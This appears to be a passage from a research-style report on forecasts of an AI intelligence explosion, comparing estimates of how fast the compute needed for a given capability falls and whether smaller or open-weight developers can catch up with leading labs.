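Several forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because of evidence that AI was already speeding up one laboratory. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. He argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before any AI could start an explosion, slightly less capable AI would already be transforming the economy.

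| Forecaster | Expectation | View of the premises |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | Largely accepts them, unless people deliberately slow AI development |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly by 2027 | Largely accepts them, but thinks current models can't yet do all the research |
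| Christiano | An explosion without a sudden jump | Accepts that AI can speed up AI research, but doubts that it would do so long before it changed the economy |
| Naam | Very rapid progress, but no sudden explosion soon | Doubts that the returns are high enough, even if AI does all the research |

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest timeline gave only a 50% chance that AI would match the best AI researchers before 2029. Patel changed his mind just as quickly. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

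Naam uses the model that Cunningham and colleagues developed, but by their figures the feedback loop falls short of sustained acceleration by a factor of less than two. His much larger shortfall therefore depends on more pessimistic figures for how much AI helps research or how much research achieves. He also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is strong evidence against that claim, at least for Anthropic. It weakens his main argument much less, since a doubling could still level off.

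Christiano's prediction about the economy has held up less well so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives in a 2026 survey said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If METR is right, AI has doubled the pace of progress at a leading laboratory before having much measurable effect on the rest of the economy. However, there has still been no sudden jump, and the economic effects may be late.

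Forecasters have tended to underestimate how much AI research would speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In an August 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8%. Anthropic may have achieved a good part of that increase within fourteen months. This is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, but Mowshowitz's claim that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away depends on extending a trend that is only about a year old.

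AI researchers disagree along similar lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, who see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their own products. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use, where the public could not see them. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

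## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Published estimates of how much more efficient AI software becomes each year range from less than twofold to about 60-fold. People arguing about a software explosion often assume about threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives three- to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because the data is poor. They also measure different things, so a figure that suits one purpose may be badly wrong for another.

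### Measuring the requirement

Researchers can measure the compute needed for a capability, such as a certain score on a test, by finding the model that reached it with the least training compute. If the record is 10²⁵ FLOP at first and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later, the requirement has fallen fivefold in that year.

The record can only fall or stay the same, and it falls in steps. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a 244-million-fold fall in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this absurd result as a warning. A likelier explanation for the gap is that xAI used more compute than it needed. The record is the least compute any developer has actually used, which may be well above what the best methods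 of the day required.

Researchers call the fall in this record *catch-up progress*, because it starts once some model has already reached the capability. *Frontier progress* is the improvement that better methods and data bring to the most capable models. To measure frontier progress directly, researchers would have to find out how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's best model. Nobody will spend that much money to train an outdated model, so researchers estimate frontier progress from a scaling law, a formula that relates training compute to performance across models of different sizes.

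Matching an existing capability is often easier than reaching a new one. A developer who follows knows that the goal is reachable, may have heard how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. The compute needed for an old capability could therefore fall tenfold in a year in which better methods improved the best models much less. Catch-up progress affects how many organisations could build a model as capable as an earlier leader, while an intelligence explosion depends on progress at the frontier.

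### Estimates from past models

In an early estimate, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months.

For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles or in an older collection called Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law:

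L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no model could avoid, and the other symbols are constants. The researchers then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year, so a model from 2020 counts as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really did. The growth rates that best fitted the data implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to three.

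Cunningham and colleagues compare this approach to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore distorts the estimate of software progress. The 2024 study also assumes that all laboratories had equally good software at any one time. Its estimate would be too low if the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, because some of the methods' effect would be attributed to compute, and too high if smaller laboratories had to be more inventive. Ho, in his 2026 review for Epoch AI, calls one version of this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The 2024 study also covers only pre-training, the main phase of training, and leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

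The *Rosetta Stone* paper looks at newer models and a wider range of abilities. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their statistical model places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, much as a chess website can give ratings to both players and puzzles. They then assumed that

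capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had trained the models within each generation by the same recipe at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant, the logarithm of compute must then fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, and since e^1.77 is about 6, the requirement falls sixfold a year.

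This figure is based on just 12 LLaMA models. If b rose at the same pace, the value of k for LLaMA 2 (0.20) would give a 4.4-fold fall, and the value for LLaMA 3.1 (0.12) would give a fall of almost 12-fold. The paper's range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Other analyses of the same data gave falls of 2.7-fold to 20-fold. The researchers also measured catch-up progress directly, by tracking the compute record within narrow bands of capability. The median fall was tenfold a year, but falls in individual bands ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

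Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, prefers the direct method. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher chose a series of score levels on a composite index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each level, Scher fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median fall in compute across the levels was 16-fold a year. When Scher weighted the levels subjectively, the average was almost 60-fold.

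The higher figure depends heavily on a single level, at which the line implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. Scher's forecast for the next year was 20-fold, well below the 60 in the title, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

After reviewing these and other estimates, Ho puts the fall at tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This is more a judgement than a measurement. It is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it includes the later phases of training. For instance, the first reasoning models brought gains on some science and mathematics tests that would otherwise have taken about ten times the compute. But companies publish so little about the compute they use in these phases that outsiders can't work out a trend.

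### Estimates from small experiments

Past models differ in many ways at once. Experiments can hold most of these factors fixed, but so far researchers have done this only with very small models.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that METR also studied. Contestants all use the same data and models of about the same size, so any saving must come from better methods. Keeping the chips busier can shorten training without reducing the number of operations, but Gundlach estimates that this made training only about 1.1 times faster. The rest of the saving came from using fewer operations (FLOP).

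In total the contestants cut the compute about 30-fold, starting from a recipe close to the one for GPT-2. Gundlach spreads this over the seven years since GPT-2 came out and gets 1.6-fold a year. Seven years is a fairer period than the two years of the contest, because the contestants also used tricks that other people had found earlier. Counting only the two years would give more than fivefold a year. Some of the tricks work only at one scale, and the contest's founder doesn't expect all of them to carry over to large models.

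Better data would reduce the compute needed roughly another tenfold over the seven years, bringing the total reduction to about 2.2-fold a year. The estimate for data is less certain because OpenAI never said how many passes it made over GPT-2's training text.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better training methods. They chose a published training recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute requirement 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give.

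Data quality may matter less for large models. Junk text wastes a small network's limited capacity, but a large network can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to be trained on the same text dozens of times. Most of the data sets were different selections from the same web crawl, which limits how much better selection can help.

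Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that most of what is called "algorithmic progress" comes from better data, although he saw signs that methods had begun to contribute more, such as reinforcement learning that finally worked and new network designs from DeepSeek. Gundlach is less convinced that data matters so much. OpenAI's GPT-2 was trained on a small data set repeated many times, and much of the later saving in compute came from training models on more text with less repetition. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four.

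### Three years at each rate

The halving time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log(annual fall), where the annual fall is the factor by which the compute needed drops each year. The table applies each annual rate to a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Halving time | Requirement after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, data and methods | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
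| Gundlach | Small models, methods only | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | Most capable models, many benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Ho, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10²² FLOP |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3 months | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
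| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 2 months | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

If the compute needed to train the model falls 1.6-fold a year, a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would still need four weeks to train it three years from now. If it falls 60-fold a year, one of those chips would need 13 hours.

The last row is hard to believe. Its requirement is about 20,000 times smaller than Forethought's figure for a human lifetime of learning. Two and a half years of records are weak evidence that machines will learn that efficiently by a particular date, and those years included the one-time introduction of reasoning models. Scher forecast only one year ahead.

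Gains from distillation can run out, as those from filtering can. Once a small model has learned as much from a stronger one as its size allows, further gains require a better teacher or student model. The low rates in the table could also mislead, since they come from small models trained without reinforcement learning. All of these estimates describe research done largely by people. If AI is now speeding up the search for better methods, as METR found at Anthropic, the compute requirement may fall faster than in the past.

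### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated rate depends heavily on the choice of test. Better data can teach a model to answer the kind of question in a benchmark while improving its prediction of ordinary text much less. For example, developers can match GPT-2 on some tests of common sense with far less compute by training on educational web pages, but Gundlach notes that such pages may simply resemble the tests. Companies may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. To check for this, *Rosetta Stone* compared benchmarks that companies publicise with ones they don't. Models did slightly better on the publicised ones, a gap equivalent to about a twofold difference in compute by the paper's own conversion, but it wasn't statistically significant.

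Distillation lowers a model's recorded training compute because the usual accounting covers only the student's training, not the much larger run that produced the teacher. This is reasonable for measuring catch-up progress, since a latecomer can often use a teacher that someone else trained, but it is misleading for frontier progress. When Ho, Denain and colleagues added distilled models back in, their main estimate fell from sixfold to about fivefold, although one would expect it to rise. Their original exclusion may have missed many distilled models, because companies often don't disclose that they used distillation.

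Companies also keep the training compute of many closed models secret, and these missing figures can bias the results either way. If the first model to reach some score was efficient but its compute is unknown, the record starts with a less efficient model, and the later fall looks steeper than it was. If the missing model is the latest and most efficient one, the fall looks too shallow. Each level has only a handful of record-setting models, so one missing model can change the slope a great deal.

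Reasoning models complicate this further because they do more computation for each answer. Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart, and found that the later one performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it also wrote much longer answers, which cost more to produce. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of using models falls five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score, with about threefold of that due to better algorithms.

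### Methods that save more at larger scale

Ho was suspicious of his own best guess, that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate its software would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks don't look that different. One possible explanation is better data; another is that some methods save little compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones.

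Suppose that a new method halves the compute for a run that would have taken 10¹⁹ FLOP under the old method, and that the saving doubles whenever the old-method run is ten times larger:

| Compute under the old method | Compute under the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2-fold |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8-fold |
| 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 32-fold |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²² FLOP | 128-fold |

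A university group working at 10¹⁹ FLOP saves half its compute, while a company that had planned a run of 10²⁵ FLOP saves more than 99%.

Suppose nobody invents anything else, and the company keeps using the new method but trains with five times as much compute each year. The largest runs have grown about that fast, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The compute the old method would need to match the company's latest model grows tenfold each year, so the factor by which the new method saves compute doubles. Someone who compared each model with the old method would report that software efficiency was doubling every year, although the software had not changed. A latecomer trying to match the company's first model would still need the same amount of compute the company used for it, however many years had passed.

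The measured growth in a model's efficiency depends on the method it is compared with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) considers a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" Transformers, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year compared with the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but by 0% compared with ordinary Transformers, because the saving over those stays at a factor of two.

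### The Gundlach experiments

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012–2023. They first undid individual refinements in a small modern Transformer, such as the way it keeps track of word order, to see how much more compute it then needed. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than twofold, and their effects overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the switch from the older type of network, would have given a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold.

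The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's leading models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A Transformer without the later refinements improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so the refinements helped, but their benefit grew little in larger runs.

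The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule for dividing additional compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most of the increase to enlarge the network, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. The earlier rule had wasted little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from published formulas and did not test it by training models.

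They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers saved 352-fold.
- Chinchilla rebalancing saved 3.7-fold.
- All the other changes they counted saved 2.6-fold.

Together, these changes multiply to 3,360-fold, allowing for rounding, or about 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over ten years.

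The main weakness of this estimate is its extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline figure assumes that a straight line continues for about five more orders of magnitude. Raising or lowering the difference between the two slopes by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The two changes still account for most of the gain in each case, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total. The LSTMs may also have done badly because researchers have spent much less effort learning how to scale them.

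The list of inventions is also incomplete. The team didn't run experiments on data and stopped at 2023. It treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with scale. If those studies are right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of the progress.

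These results weaken the 2024 study's estimate more than Scher's. The 2024 study fitted a trend to models that were getting bigger, so growing returns from the Transformer could easily have looked like a stream of new inventions. Scher's figures track the least compute used to reach a fixed score. Scaling up an unchanged method can't lower that record, and the models that set Scher's records did use less compute than their predecessors. Distillation, better data and tuning to benchmarks could still explain those records.

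Catch-up progress may also slow as the compute needed for a given capability falls, because better methods help less at smaller scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that these methods had helped least in small training runs. A method that reduces compute 128-fold on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP may reduce it only twofold on a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Byrnes's breakdown

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models have had anything like a steady exponential improvement in their core methods. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which he presents as a quick analysis by a non-expert, he divides progress into five parts:

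- Better learning algorithms, meaning the Transformer itself and then perhaps another tenfold saving from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year.
- Techniques that let a model work with much longer texts, which are probably very important but hard to express as a saving.
- Engineering that makes a particular set of chips run the same computation faster.
- Better data, including the outputs of stronger models.
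- New kinds of training and use, such as reasoning at length, which change what a model can do and aren't really about efficiency.

The third part can't produce endless exponential growth, because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. It also leaves the number of operations unchanged. Byrnes suspects that it inflates some insiders' estimates. If a company buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more often, and then fixes the problem, it might record the fix as software progress even though the fix only restored the earlier level of use.

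Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The price therefore fell about 600-fold, halving every nine months, which is close to the familiar eight-month figure. Byrnes suggests that this fall could break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, so on that split the operations needed fell 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. The split is partly guesswork, but it shows how the price of training can fall much faster than the FLOP required.

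### If most progress depends on scale

In its notes, Forethought considers what to expect if most past progress came from scale-dependent methods, using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper that gave a higher total efficiency gain. On those figures, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for each year's largest training runs, but only about every 13 months for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even at that fixed scale, most of the gain came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

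These figures strengthen the objection that a fixed stock of chips would hold back a software explosion. Forethought also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. If each new scale makes a different set of methods worthwhile, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers will find at untried scales. A laboratory that could train with 10³² FLOP might discover many improvements that do nothing at 10²⁷, and AI researchers might then work through them quickly. The argument is sound, but it only widens the uncertainty, and it applies to an explosion that starts after much more computing power exists.

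Larger runs also make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. At a scale where a good Transformer needs 1,000 times less compute than an LSTM for the same performance, even a badly implemented one might need 100 times less, which would be hard to miss. In a small run, the same flawed Transformer might do worse than the LSTM. Researchers may therefore overlook a valuable method for years and then find it once their experiments are large enough. This matters for any attempt to hold back progress by limiting research or compute.

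It is still unclear whether the later phases of training depend on scale in the same way. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably does, because training can reward only the successes a model achieves, and a weak model may never solve a hard problem. Forethought also cites a paper which found that data filtering helps small training runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. If so, progress in filtering has lowered the compute requirement more for small models than for large ones, whereas the Transformer lowered it more for large models.

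## Who gains when capability becomes cheaper

Better methods help every developer that knows them, including the leader. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of how developers with different budgets benefit from the access effect (the same performance for less money) and the performance effect (more performance for the same money).

### Why large investors stay ahead

The model has three kinds of developer: large investors who advance the state of the art, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. Suppose that an ability appears once an AI system passes a certain level of performance. As methods and chips improve, the large investors reach that level first, the companies later and the individuals and academics last. By then the large investors have moved on to abilities that nobody had at the start, so the order of the developers stays the same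 even as each ability spreads.

A firm with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs methods 100 times as efficient as today's to match the leader's present model. If efficiency triples each year, that takes about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). If it grows tenfold each year, it takes 2 years. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years, which shortens these times to 3.2 and 1.7 years. The wait is longer if the new methods help less in small training runs than in large ones.

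The leader's methods improve 100-fold over the same period. If its budget hasn't changed, it still has 100 times the firm's effective compute and a 4.2-year lead, or 2 years at the faster rate.

Leaders' budgets have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the leader's training budget grows fourfold a year, the firm's stays fixed, and efficiency triples each year for both, the firm still matches today's leading model after 4.2 years. But it will be about 5.5 years late in matching the model the leader builds next year, and 8 years late in matching the one the leader builds three years from now. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year for both, that last delay is 3.8 years.

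Large investors stay ahead as a group, but the lead changes often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on Epoch AI's capability index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay there was about seven weeks.

The analysis so far assumes that everyone has the same methods, an assumption that Pilz and colleagues later drop. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mostly when employees change companies. Some large companies also design their own chips and pay less for them than outside customers do. Unpublished methods and cheaper chips both lengthen the firm's wait.

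### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT think that a small budget will eventually be almost as good as a huge one. Their paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), compares two developers who each start with $1,000 of training compute. One increases its budget 3.6-fold every year, close to the growth in Anthropic's spending, and the other keeps its budget fixed. Both benefit from methods that double effective compute every eight months and from chips that double in power every two years.

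Together, those improvements quadruple the effective compute of a fixed budget each year. The growing budget gains 4 × 3.6, or 14.4-fold. But extra compute reduces prediction error by less and less. To see the effect, suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the error that a model could in principle avoid, and set that error at 100 for both developers at the start:

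| Year | Error, fixed budget | Error, growing budget | Gap | Larger budget ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 | 47 |
| 5 | 34 | 13 | 21 | 605 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 366,000 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 221 million |

The gap between the two developers' models widens for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though one developer is by then spending far more than the other. The MIT researchers expect users to find it harder and harder to tell the two models apart. They also expect diminishing returns from extra computation at the time of use.

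However, the gap shrinks only if one subtracts one model's error from the other's. The ratio keeps growing in the richer developer's favor, with the fixed-budget model making about 1.8 times as much avoidable error in year 3 and about seven times as much in year 10. Which comparison matters depends on the work. If one model goes wrong in 0.7% of the steps of a task and another in 0.1%, few people would notice the difference in a short conversation. But on a 500-step task where any mistake ruins the result, the first model would succeed 3% of the time and the second 61%. Prediction error isn't the same as mistakes per step, but the example shows how a small difference in error rates can make a very large difference in usefulness.

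The MIT researchers are unsure that their model would hold for a new training paradigm, or for AI that learns from synthetic data and goes beyond imitating people. They also make an exception for contests. A slightly better trading program can take most of the profit, so a developer who keeps spending more may keep winning, at least until both sides perform almost perfectly.

Falling costs are most likely to help others catch up with the leaders on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had little left to gain and everyone else could catch up. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the performance effect (each actor gets better results from the same resources) fades near a ceiling, while the access effect (more actors can reach a given level) continues. A fixed dangerous ability might behave similarly,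 since the leader's advantage doesn't matter to an actor who needs only that ability. It is much less clear that AI research has a ceiling anywhere near present abilities.

### Whether leaders will keep spending

Leading developers would lose their advantage faster if better methods led them to buy fewer chips. Many commentators predicted that developers would buy fewer in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention with R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Training V3 had taken only about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. A few weeks later, Epoch AI argued that spending on compute would rise instead.

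Who gains depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the price of an AI service halves and customers buy three times as much, total spending rises by half. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter. Using a resource more efficiently sometimes leads people to use more of it in total, and those who expect spending to rise often cite this effect, called the Jevons paradox. But more efficient cars, for example, have mostly saved their owners money on fuel.

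As computers became cheaper, their share of economic output rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. Spending on AI could level off for the same reason once everyone has a good enough assistant. Epoch AI expects AI to be different because it could replace human labour, and wages make up about 60% of US output, compared with about 0.6% for all computing hardware.

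Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while the methods were improving, so efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. This doesn't prove that better methods caused the rise, since investors were also responding to what the new models could do. The trend has continued since R1. Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter of 2026 was more than 20 times its bill for all of 2023.

DeepSeek's methods help other developers copy existing models. Epoch AI also expects the methods to work in very large training runs, which gives the leading developers a reason to train bigger models.

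### Training a model

People who want to use a model can train one, download a finished one, or pay to use one that runs on somebody else's computers. These routes differ a great deal in cost and delay.

Training is the most expensive route, though its price is falling. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

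Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using it more cleverly. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to look for ways to use less compute. But the leaders can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

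Copying is easier than inventing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. But the leaders can copy useful methods too, and a follower who learns a method on the day of a release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

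Training on the outputs of a stronger model helps followers the most, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI weakly guesses that it cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and the compute needed for a narrow one by much more. It takes little text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI concludes that a laboratory probably can't fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though it admits the evidence is limited.

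Its own data includes a case that looks better for the followers. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with an estimated 11 times the training compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, though, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. By the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2, which scored 154.

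Figures like these cover only the final training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so a newcomer without a working training recipe would need several times the compute of the final run.

### Downloading a model

Someone who downloads a model needs neither the recipe nor the training run. The delay then depends on how soon somebody releases the weights of a good enough model. Raschka measures this by taking the day on which a model's weights became public and looking back to the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were between two and six months behind at launch. Other measures give longer delays:

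| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, at release, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI's general capability index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

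The cyber figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the last two are from *How far behind are open models?*. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but they can't easily tune it to secret questions. The private tests are probably a better guide to performance on new problems, and they suggest that the usual comparisons understate the lag by almost half. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case every figure in the table is too low.

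The gap hasn't been closing, although the meek-models argument implies that it eventually will. It was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it widened slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the makers of open-weight models have also been increasing their budgets, and the argument is consistent with years of widening first. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the best closed models keep making new tasks possible and leave open ones "in a state of perpetual catch-up".

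This route also depends on a few companies' decisions. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu moved towards open models after R1. If the best open-weight developers stopped releasing weights, the lag would grow by a day every day, no matter how efficient training became.

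The largest open-weight models also need more than a home computer. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single top-of-the-range gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

In July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with about 31 billion parameters. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, it got 71% against o1's 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so small models may take somewhat longer to match frontier models in everyday use.

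There is also a limit to how far a model can shrink without losing much of its ability. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller networks, the version with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 29%. On an easier mathematics test the scores were 94% and 84%, so that test alone would understate how much ability the smaller model had lost.

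### Renting a model

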